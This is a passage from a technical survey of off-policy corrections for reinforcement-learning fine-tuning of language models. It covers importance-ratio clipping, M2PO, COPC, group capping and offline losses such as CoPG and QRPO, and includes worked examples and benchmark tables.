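Importance ratios remove the bias from an update on old responses, but a few large ratios can outweigh the rest of the batch. Nearly every method that uses the ratios also limits them, which reintroduces some of the bias. The methods differ mainly in which tokens or responses they down-weight or remove, and in how much information they require about the policy that generated the responses.

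In the formulas that follow, $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio of one token and $w$ that of the whole response:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},\qquad w=\prod_t\rho_t$$

### Clipping, capping and dropping

PPO's loss takes the smaller of two terms, which hides what it does to a token. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, rewrite its gradient with a mask. Each token contributes $m_t\,\rho_tA_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where

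$$m_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }A_t\ge0\text{ and }\rho_t\le1+\varepsilon\\1 & \text{if }A_t<0\text{ and }\rho_t\ge1-\varepsilon\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction of its advantage. PPO does not clip the ratio when the probability has moved in the opposite direction, so it multiplies the gradient by 50 for a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50.

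Truncation caps the ratio instead, using $\min(\rho_t,C)$ as a fixed weight. Every token still contributes to the gradient, but those whose probability has risen most under the current model get less weight than the full ratio would give them. Masking discards a token whenever its ratio lies outside a set range, whatever the sign of the advantage. It removes the most noise but also the most data. Some papers also call truncation "clipping", although it only shrinks a token's gradient where PPO's clipping removes it.

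All three rules also work on whole responses. A token's ratio corrects for how likely that token is after the text before it. It doesn't correct for how likely the earlier text is, or for what the old policy wrote afterward. The response ratio $w$ covers all of this, but it becomes extreme in long responses. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token ratios:

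$$s=w^{1/|y|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\rho_t\Big)$$

For the earlier example of a 1,000-token response with a ratio of about 22,000, the geometric mean is 1.01. It is much less noisy, but it is not an importance ratio, so weighting by it does not turn an average over old responses into one over new ones. It also varies so little that the clipping range must be very narrow. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, ran GSPO with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004.

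This example shows which samples each rule keeps in a group of four two-token responses, two better than average and two worse. The entries below the response ratios are the factors that multiply each token's gradient, before any division by length.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Token ratios | 2.0, 0.9 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0.3, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.4 |
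| Response ratio | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0, 0.9 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0, −1.0 | −2.0, −1.4 |
| Token truncation at 1.5 | 1.5, 0.9 | 1.1, 1.0 | −0.3, −1.0 | −1.5, −1.4 |
| Token masking, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0, 0.9 | 1.1, 1.0 | 0, −1.0 | 0, 0 |
| Response truncation at 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.1, 1.1 | −0.3, −0.3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Response masking above 1.2 | 0, 0 | 1.1, 1.1 | −0.3, −0.3 | 0, 0 |
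| GSPO, 0.8 to 1.2 for illustration | 0, 0 | 1.05, 1.05 | 0, 0 | −1.67, −1.67 |

PPO clipping keeps six of the eight tokens but changes the balance between good and bad responses. Without any limit, the positive factors add up to 5.0 and the negative ones to −4.7. After clipping, the totals are 3.0 and −4.4, so the update mostly lowers the probability of text. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of imbalance in off-policy training, where negative-advantage samples dominate the gradient.

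### One policy for age, another for step size

PPO measures how far a token has moved since the behavior policy wrote it. If the response is old on arrival, the token can be outside the clipping range before the learner has used it even once. Decoupled PPO, which Jacob Hilton, Karl Cobbe and John Schulman introduced in 2022, adds a more recent policy $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, called the proximal policy:

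$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(u_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t\big),\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

The weight $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ corrects for the data's age, while clipping depends only on $u_t$, the change since the proximal policy. In the example, PPO drops the opening token of response 1 because its ratio is 2.0. Suppose the proximal policy gave that token 1.8 times its original probability. The learner has then raised the probability by only 11% since the proximal policy, so decoupled PPO keeps the token with its full weight of 2.0. The drawback is noisier updates, because the formula doesn't limit $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$.

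AReaL uses this loss. The learner has to run the model over the whole batch once more at the start of each training step to get the proximal policy's probabilities. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, measured this at 4 to 8 s per step. They replace it with an interpolation between probabilities that the learner already has. For a staleness of $d\ge1$,

$$\log\pi_{\text{prox}}=\frac1d\log\mu+\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)\log\pi_\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u_t=\rho_t^{1/d}$$

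A token with a ratio of 2.0 and a staleness of four has $u_t\approx1.19$, just inside the range. Requiring $\rho_t^{1/d}\le1.2$ is the same as requiring $\rho_t\le1.2^d$, which gives an upper limit of 1.2 for data one update old, 2.07 for data four updates old and 6.19 for data ten updates old. A-3PO is therefore equivalent to PPO with a clipping range that widens as data ages. Guan and colleagues prove more generally that interpolating between the two policies only moves the limits on the original ratio. *Stale but Stable* instead tightens its limit as data ages, so the field has not settled whether the range should widen or narrow.

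Li and colleagues tested A-3PO on mathematics with automatically checked answers.

| Model and data | Method | Final reward | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | Synchronous GRPO | 0.793 | 2.36 |
| | Decoupled PPO | 0.797 | 1.82 |
| | A-3PO | 0.791 | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math-17k | Synchronous GRPO | 0.443 | 26.15 |
| | Decoupled PPO | 0.627 | 16.10 |
| | A-3PO | 0.623 | 14.54 |

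A-3PO's headline speedup of 1.8 is relative to synchronous training, and it was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as ordinary decoupled PPO. The large model's synchronous run ended with a far lower reward than either asynchronous run. Training on fresh data should not lower the reward that much, so the settings probably did not suit the synchronous baseline.

### A limit for the batch instead of the token

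Zheng and colleagues tested whether models learn poorly from very old responses because the responses are no longer useful or because the loss function makes poor use of them. They stored each response for 256 updates before training on it once. With GRPO, the model learned more slowly on this data than on fresh data and reached lower final performance. Without clipping, it learned much faster at first, in some runs as fast as on fresh data, but later collapsed, a pattern they call "prosperity before collapse".

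Clipping removed few tokens, but they were important. On Qwen2.5-32B, it affected 0.05% of tokens with fresh data and 1.22% with the old data. Across 90 million tokens from a 7-billion-parameter run, the model was least certain what to write next at the tokens with the most extreme ratios. The words GRPO clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which set the direction of a solution.

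Their method, second-moment trust policy optimization (M2PO), puts a limit on the average squared log-ratio of a batch:

$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}(\log\rho_t)^2\le0.04$$

$T$ contains only the tokens that PPO might clip, meaning those that have already moved in the direction of their advantage. While the average squared log-ratio over $T$ exceeds 0.04, M2PO drops the token with the largest squared log-ratio and recalculates. Without squaring, log-ratios of opposite sign would cancel, so the average could be small even in a batch with many extreme values.

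The example group has three tokens of this kind, with ratios of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3. The average of their squared log ratios is 0.65, so M2PO drops the 0.3 and the 2.0, just as PPO does. If the batch also held 97 such tokens with ratios of 1.01, the average would be 0.02 and M2PO would keep all 100. M2PO therefore keeps outliers as long as they are rare. Like PPO, it places no limit on tokens that have moved the wrong way, so response 4 keeps its weights of −2.0 and −1.4.

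The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in a readable format.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
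| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | not tested | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | not tested | 52.6% |

M2PO matched or beat training on fresh data for five of the six models and came within half a point for the sixth. A test on programming problems gave a similar result. However, each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of every method, especially those whose performance peaks and then declines.

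GRPO lost accuracy in Zheng and colleagues' experiments but did not collapse. The runs in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* used the same learning rate and collapsed at much lower staleness. One plausible reason for the difference is that Zheng and colleagues compared the learner with the policy that generated the data, so clipping took effect. Clipping may not have taken effect in the scaling runs.

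### Old responses with a negative advantage

A token's ratio can be close to 1 even though the response has become very unlikely under the current model. In response 3, the current model is much less likely to write the opening token, but the next token has a ratio of 1.0. PPO drops the opening token and still trains on the rest of the response, which the current model would rarely reach.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse to this situation. Widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning on stale data, consistent with the M2PO result. But tokens with a low ratio and a negative advantage then triggered collapses, and the paper traces the damage to updates on the text that follows such a token.

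DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, removes these responses whole. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the training of that model ignored a response if its advantage was negative and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\delta$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of GSPO's geometric mean. It is 0.60 for response 3 and −0.51 for response 4, so a threshold of 0.5 removes response 3 and keeps response 4. The rule keeps good responses however old they are. The reasoning is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and a mistake it would no longer make can mislead it. Since $\mu$ is the probability that the generation software reported, both staleness and numerical mismatch affect which responses the rule removes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the mask stabilized some otherwise unstable runs, but does not compare scores with and without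 it.

Its rewards were closer to preference feedback than those in most work in this area. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, and a reward model that evaluated responses to general tasks against a rubric for each prompt.

DeepSeek also corrected the KL penalty, which matters more in preference training than in mathematics. DeepSeek multiplies the $K_3$ estimate by the token's importance ratio. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ as before, the gradients without and with this correction are:

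$$\nabla K_3=(1-q)\nabla\log\pi_\theta,\qquad \nabla(\rho_tK_3)=-\rho_t\log q\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

If the reference policy assigns a token 100 times the probability that the learner does, the uncorrected penalty gives that token a weight of 99 in the gradient. The correction helps even on fresh data, where the ratio is 1, because it changes the weight to $\log100\approx4.6$, the correct value for the gradient of the KL divergence. On old data, it adjusts for the change in each token's probability given the preceding text, but that text still comes from the old policy.

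Importance ratios also require the generator's and learner's probabilities to cover the same set of tokens. Generators often sample only from the most likely tokens, while the learner computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek records which tokens the generator excluded and excludes them when computing the learner's probabilities too.

### Advantages that go stale

Token ratios do not correct the advantages, which still depend on how the old policy continued each response. If a response begins well but the old policy finishes it badly, the low reward counts against the good beginning, even if the current model would have continued differently. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this advantage staleness. Their method, coupled off-policy correction, is a form of PPO that adjusts both the weights and the advantages.

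If $V$ is PPO's value function, the residual $\delta_j=r_j+V_{j+1}-V_j$ measures how much token $j$ changed the expected reward. In the paper's settings, the ordinary advantage of a token is the sum of its own residual and all later ones. COPC weights the later residuals by clipped importance ratios $\bar\rho_j$:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j>t}\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

A two-token response might receive a final reward of 0 after the value function predicted 0.5 at the start and 0.7 after the first token. The residuals are then 0.2 and −0.7, and the first token's ordinary advantage is their sum, −0.5, even though that token raised the predicted reward. If the current model is half as likely to write the second token as the model that generated the response, weighting the second residual by the unclipped ratio of 0.5 gives an advantage of −0.15. Clipping the ratio at 0.8 gives −0.36. COPC corrects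 the value function's training targets in the same way. In the policy update, it masks tokens whose ratio falls outside a separate range.

The two corrections interact, because an error in the advantage matters more for a token with a large weight. Hu and colleagues predicted that a narrow masking range would work best with a loose advantage correction, and a wide range with a strict one. They tested this on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with data 8, 12 and 16 steps old. At all three ages, loosening the advantage correction improved accuracy when the masking range was narrow and reduced it when the range was wide.

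The main comparison used mathematics with tool use and question answering by searching Wikipedia, both with answers that a program can check.

| Method | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Search, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| V-trace, the correction from IMPALA | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| DAPO, a GRPO variant | 46.4% | 41.3% |
| AReaL's decoupled loss | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
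| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

Correcting the advantages added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search, and prevented a sharp decline late in the search run. A COPC step took about 1% longer than a step of asynchronous PPO.

COPC's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was comparable at staleness levels of 8 and 64 steps. The test covers only one benchmark and includes no other method, so it does not show whether other methods would tolerate such stale data too. COPC also needs a value function, unlike GRPO and RLOO. It would fit most naturally into preference training that already uses PPO, but the paper does not test it with a reward model.

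### Capping a whole group

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, return to ratios for whole responses and limit their average over the group of $G$ responses to one prompt. Group-mass capping multiplies every ratio in the group by the same number:

$$\hat w_i=w_i\min\Big(1,\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\bar w}\Big),\qquad\bar w=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}w_j$$

The response ratios in the example average 1.5. Capping the average at 1.2 reduces each ratio by a fifth, to 1.44, 0.88, 0.24 and 2.24. This makes the group's update smaller without changing its direction. Masking every response with a ratio above 1.2 would instead remove 77% of the total weight. One very large ratio can still dominate its group after capping, since the relative weights stay the same.

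The convergence result concerns the size of the gradient, which approaches zero as training nears a point where small changes no longer improve the average reward. After $N$ updates with a suitable learning rate, the average squared gradient is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{N}}+\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^3\,\bar\tau_4}{\log^2(1+2\varepsilon)\,N^4}\right)^{1/5}$$

where $\bar\tau_4$ is the average fourth power of the staleness. The left term is the usual rate without delay. With a suitable cap, $\bar\tau_4$ can grow as fast as $N^{3/2}$ without slowing that rate. For 10,000 updates this corresponds to delays of roughly 32, ignoring constants. For a tight cap, the delay term grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ before tuning the learning rate, against $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for masking individual responses, a method called TIC-GRPO.

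The theorem does not guarantee a good final policy, and it rests on strong assumptions, including that every token the system generates has at least some fixed minimum probability and that the system does not discard slow responses. The paper also argues that larger groups need less correction, since the ratios average 1 over everything the old policy might write, but it shows this only where every ratio stays within a fixed distance of 1. With long responses, single ratios can reach the thousands, and the average of a typical group may be far from 1.

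With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and data 128 updates old, group-mass capping scored 59.0% on MATH500, compared with 55.4% for TIC-GRPO and 35.3% for ordinary GRPO. He and colleagues then simulated a system in which longer responses arrive later and responses are on average about 140 to 160 updates old. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks over several sampled answers. A verifier supplied the rewards.

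| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| VCPO | 38.8% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| TIC-GRPO | 37.8% | 51.8% | 58.0% |
| Group-mass capping | 41.5% | 56.2% | 59.6% |

Its lead over TIC-GRPO was smaller when the models always chose the most likely token, and on the 4-billion-parameter model TIC-GRPO was slightly ahead.

### When the old probabilities are missing

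The ratio $\rho_t$ mixes numerical mismatch with staleness. Guan and colleagues separate them by inserting $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the probability that the training software would have computed with the weights that generated the token:

$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{numerical mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Numerical mismatch and staleness need different limits. Mismatch is an error in either direction, so a narrow range around 1 suits it. Staleness reflects real learning, so it needs PPO's one-sided rule with a wider range. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that truncating the mismatch ratio did not keep GRPO from failing on data 256 updates old, though it slightly improved M2PO.

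In an asynchronous system, however, the learner has often overwritten the old weights by the time a response arrives, and different versions may have written parts of one response. Guan and colleagues compare three ways to obtain the exact values:

- Keep copies of earlier weights and reload them. For a 30-billion-parameter model this took 76 GB of memory and 150 s of extra time.
- Give a separate model the job of computing old probabilities while the learner trains. This cut the time from 305 s to 284 s with one division of the GPUs and raised it from 237 s to 254 s with another.
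- Pause generation before every update and compute the probabilities of all unfinished responses while the weights still exist, which brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was meant to remove.

As a substitute that uses fewer resources, they keep a moving average of the learner's recent weights. They set its decay so that the average is near the middle of the range of versions in use, and reset it to the current weights when fewer than 90% of tokens remain after masking and clipping. For the 30-billion-parameter model, this took 15 GB and 34 s.

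The tests used simulated customer service and delivery tasks, with data at most three versions old. These are averages over five task domains.

| Source of the old probabilities | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever recent version the learner holds | 39.4% | 42.3% |
| Interpolation, similar to A-3PO | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Moving average | 42.6% | 46.9% |
| Exact, from stored weights | 44.2% | 47.8% |

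Interpolation did about as well as using a recent version, as Li and colleagues also found in mathematics. The exact values and the moving average did better than both, even though the data was only slightly old.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, do without old probabilities entirely. The learner receives only the tokens and the reward. Let $S_i$ be the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the tokens of response $i$, which is large if the current model finds the response unlikely. The loss divides each response's term by its current size:

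$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASymPO}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\frac{S_i}{\mathrm{sg}(S_i)}$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the denominator as a constant in the gradient computation. Suppose a good response has $S=0.3$ and an old, bad one has $S=3$. The bad response's loss term would be ten times as large without the division. Dividing makes the two terms equal in size and weights the gradient of $S$ by 3.3 for the good response and −0.33 for the bad one.

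The paper proves that the positive and negative loss terms then balance exactly. This property is weaker than it sounds, because the optimizer uses the gradient of the loss, not its value. Dividing by $S$ weakens the push against unlikely bad responses, but it also strengthens the push toward good responses that are already very likely under the model.

In asynchronous training on mathematics with checked answers, the undivided loss collapsed on all three models. ASymPO stayed stable and came close to GRPO, which uses the old probabilities. Its average accuracy was 37.0% against GRPO's 37.5% on Qwen3-1.7B, 31.7% against 30.8% on Llama-3.2-3B and 45.1% against 45.5% on Qwen3-4B. Multiplying negative advantages by 0.2 also prevented collapse, with averages of 36.4%, 29.6% and 45.5% on the same models. Much of ASymPO's benefit may therefore come from weakening the updates from responses with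 negative advantages. Liu and colleagues say that learned reward models remain untested.

### Requirements, costs and conflicting baselines

The table lists what each method needs beyond the response and its score. The times come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| Method | Extra information | Extra cost | Oldest data tested | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
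| PPO or GRPO clipping | Generator's token probabilities | None | 63 updates with a preference reward model, 512 with checks | Preferences; mathematics and code |
| GSPO | Generator's token probabilities | None reported | 256 updates | Mathematics |
| Decoupled PPO | The same, plus a recent policy's probabilities | 4 to 8 s per step | 256 updates | Mathematics |
| A-3PO | Generator's probabilities and version number | About 0.001 s per step | Not stated | Mathematics |
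| Moving average | Generator's probabilities and averaged weights | 34 s for 30B parameters | 3 versions | Agent tasks |
| M2PO | Generator's token probabilities | About 0.03 s per update | 256 updates | Mathematics and code |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's mask | Generator's token probabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Rules and a rubric-based reward model |
| COPC | Generator's probabilities and a value function | About 1% per step over PPO | 64 steps | Mathematics and search |
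| Group-mass capping | Probability of the whole response | None reported | 512 updates | Mathematics |
| ASymPO | None | None reported | A library setting, not a number of updates | Mathematics |

In the summarization experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO learned poorly from data up to 63 updates old. This is the only result in this section from a controlled test with preference rewards, and nobody has rerun that test with the newer corrections.

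Results also differ between papers on which methods fail. AReaL's decoupled loss was the strongest of the established methods in the COPC comparison, but it performed poorly in the M2PO tests at 256 updates, where most of M2PO's rivals broke down early. VCPO stayed stable at a lag of 128 in its developers' experiments, but He and colleagues found that it scored more than 20 points below group-mass capping on the 4-billion-parameter model at a similar staleness. GRPO lost three to eleven points at 256 updates in one paper, but in another, at an average of about 140, it reached only half the accuracy of group-mass capping on the 4-billion-parameter model. GSPO remained stable in the M2PO tests but lost accuracy, and *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that raising the number of updates per batch from 4 to 16 was enough to reduce the accuracy of GSPO, GRPO and DAPO.

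Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in experimental settings. Researchers usually run rival methods with the limits from the original papers, which were chosen for much fresher data. Zheng and colleagues did this too, and when they loosened the cap of one truncation method, it collapsed more readily. The model, task and response length also affect how far the policy moves in a given number of updates, so training on data "256 updates old" may not be equally difficult in two papers. Reporting the spread of the importance ratios alongside the staleness would make results easier to compare.

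## Loss functions that accept responses from any source

Importance ratios reweight old responses as if the current model had written them. Another family of losses uses responses without reweighting and trains the model toward a target that does not depend on their source. The target comes from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$.

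### One equation for every response

Taking the logarithm of that solution and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x)$$

The left side is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in DPO. The equation holds whether the current model, an older version or a person wrote the response. Tang, Cohen and colleagues call this property generation consistency in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025).

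Now put the policy under training in place of the best one, combine the two logarithms on the right side, and call the result the penalized reward:

$$R_\theta(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

If $R_\theta$ has the same value for all possible responses, then $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Since probabilities must add up to one, only the best policy qualifies. A loss can therefore look for differences in $R_\theta$ between responses and push them toward zero. The difference between $R_\theta$ and the constant has a simple meaning:

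$$R_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The residual is positive when the model gives the response too little probability and negative when it gives too much. The formula doesn't use the behavior policy's probabilities, so it also applies to human-written text and to datasets that don't include those probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and $\beta=0.5$. The trial policy in the table is deliberately wrong.

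| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$ | 49.5 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Best policy | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| Trial policy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Penalized reward of the trial policy | 2.41 | 1.91 | 1.26 |
| Residual | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.87 |

The entries in the second row add up to $Z\approx70.1$, so the constant $\beta\log Z$ is 2.13. Under the best policy, all three penalized rewards equal 2.13. The trial policy gives A too little probability and the other two too much, with the largest error on C.

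$Z$ is easy to compute with three responses but unknown for a language model. The losses differ mainly in how they handle it.

### Averaging the constant or canceling it

Trajectory balance comes from research on generative flow networks, which are models trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. In the form that Bartoldson and colleagues use for their asynchronous system, the loss for one response is

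$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}=\Big(\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2$$

They take $K$ responses to the same prompt and estimate the constant as

$$\log\hat Z(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\Big)$$

The average penalized reward of the group is $\beta$ times this estimate, so the loss becomes the variance of the penalized rewards divided by $\beta^2$. In the example, a group with one copy of each response gives an estimate of 1.86 instead of 2.13. This makes B's probability seem slightly too low, although it is too high. The error disappears as training succeeds, because the three penalized rewards become equal and their average is then correct.

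Tang and colleagues minimize the same variance in a method called AGRO (any-generation reward optimization). For responses from a behavior policy $\mu$, its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(R_\theta(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[R_\theta(x,y')]\big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

On fresh responses, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the ordinary KL-penalized policy gradient. The baseline affects the average update on old responses, so there it has to be the average reward over the data rather than the current policy's expected reward.

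Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) avoids estimating the constant. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, subtract the penalized rewards of two responses to one prompt, which cancels $\beta\log Z$. Up to a constant factor, the update is the gradient of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPG}}=\big(R_\theta(x,y)-R_\theta(x,y')\big)^2$$

For the trial policy, the difference is 0.50 between A and B, 1.15 between A and C and 0.65 between B and C. Trajectory balance with a group of two has the same minimum and, apart from scale, the same gradient.

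On fresh pairs, CoPG has the same gradient as RLOO with two responses and the KL penalty inside the reward. The same formula remains valid on old pairs if the learner recomputes the penalty with its current weights at every update. Some RLHF programs compute the penalty only once, when they score the response, so the difference between the two penalized rewards stays the same however much the policy learns from the pair. This may partly explain why uncorrected RLOO failed on old summaries in the experiments of Noukhovitch and colleagues, but nobody has tested this.

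The three-response example is a test problem from the CoPG paper. Flet-Berliac and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs from two fixed distributions, which produced the worst response 70% and 90% of the time. CoPG still found the best policy. An ordinary policy gradient without a baseline made the starting policy worse. Policy gradient with the current policy's exact expected reward as the baseline improved the policy but converged to a suboptimal one.

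DPO trains on preference labels, not rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should beat B in 62% of comparisons. If the dataset contains wins and losses in that proportion, DPO learns the right gap between them. If the pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss with the same target gap for every pair, so it treats a narrow win like a wide one. In the three-response test, IPO converged to a different policy.

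Flet-Berliac and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on the TL;DR summarization data without generating any new responses. They trained a reward model on the human preference pairs, then used it to score the existing summaries and to rank them for DPO and IPO. With each method at its best $\beta$, CoPG reached the highest reward, and did so faster. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, it also reached higher rewards at a lower KL divergence. Because the same reward model was used for training and evaluation, these results show that CoPG optimizes a given score well, but they don't show whether people would prefer its responses.

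CoPG worked best with $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. Below that range, training became unstable and the reward dropped. This problem was visible only in newly generated responses, not in the loss on held-out data, so even a fully offline run needs some generation to check on it.

### Computing the constant from quantiles

The constant $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses. It is hard to estimate by sampling when $\beta$ is small, because a few rare responses with very high rewards determine the average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed rewards and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

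Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that the average has an exact formula. It replaces each score with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The constant is then

$$Z=\int_0^1e^{u/\beta}\,du=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

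and the loss needs only one response at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\Big(q(x,y)-\beta\log\big[\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big]-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so the model should raise the probability of responses above the 77th percentile and lower the probability of the rest. A response that beats 95% of the reference policy's responses has a target log-ratio of $(0.95-0.77)/0.1\approx1.8$, so the model should make it about six times as likely as the reference policy does. It should make a median response about 15 times less likely.

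QRPO therefore optimizes a different objective from the other losses. It considers only how a response ranks, regardless of how far its reward exceeds the others, so the best response to a prompt gets a high value even if all the responses are poor. The resulting policy behaves approximately like one that writes $1/\beta+1$ responses (11 for $\beta=0.1$) and keeps the best. The formula for $Z$ does not apply to rewards with only a few possible values, such as right or wrong, so the paper derives a separate calculation for them.

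Matrenok and colleagues estimated the quantile before training by generating between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt and comparing each training response with them. When the training responses came from the reference model, using more reference responses steadily improved the result. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the training responses were better than nearly everything the reference model wrote.

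The main tests started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. REBEL, one of the rival methods, squares the same difference as CoPG. SimPO, a relative of DPO, divides log-probabilities by response length. All methods used the same ArmoRM reward scores, which were given to DPO and SimPO as preference pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

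| | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, mostly by small margins. REBEL did no better than DPO, although CoPG had clearly beaten DPO on summaries. So using the size of the reward difference does not reliably help, even though it contains more information than a label. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the starting model scored 20.9%. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2% and REBEL to 26.1%.

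The scores did have one advantage over labels, because policies trained directly on them, with QRPO and REBEL, showed much less bias toward long responses than policies trained with DPO and SimPO on pairs that ArmoRM had ranked. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract this bias.

### Using the generator as the reference

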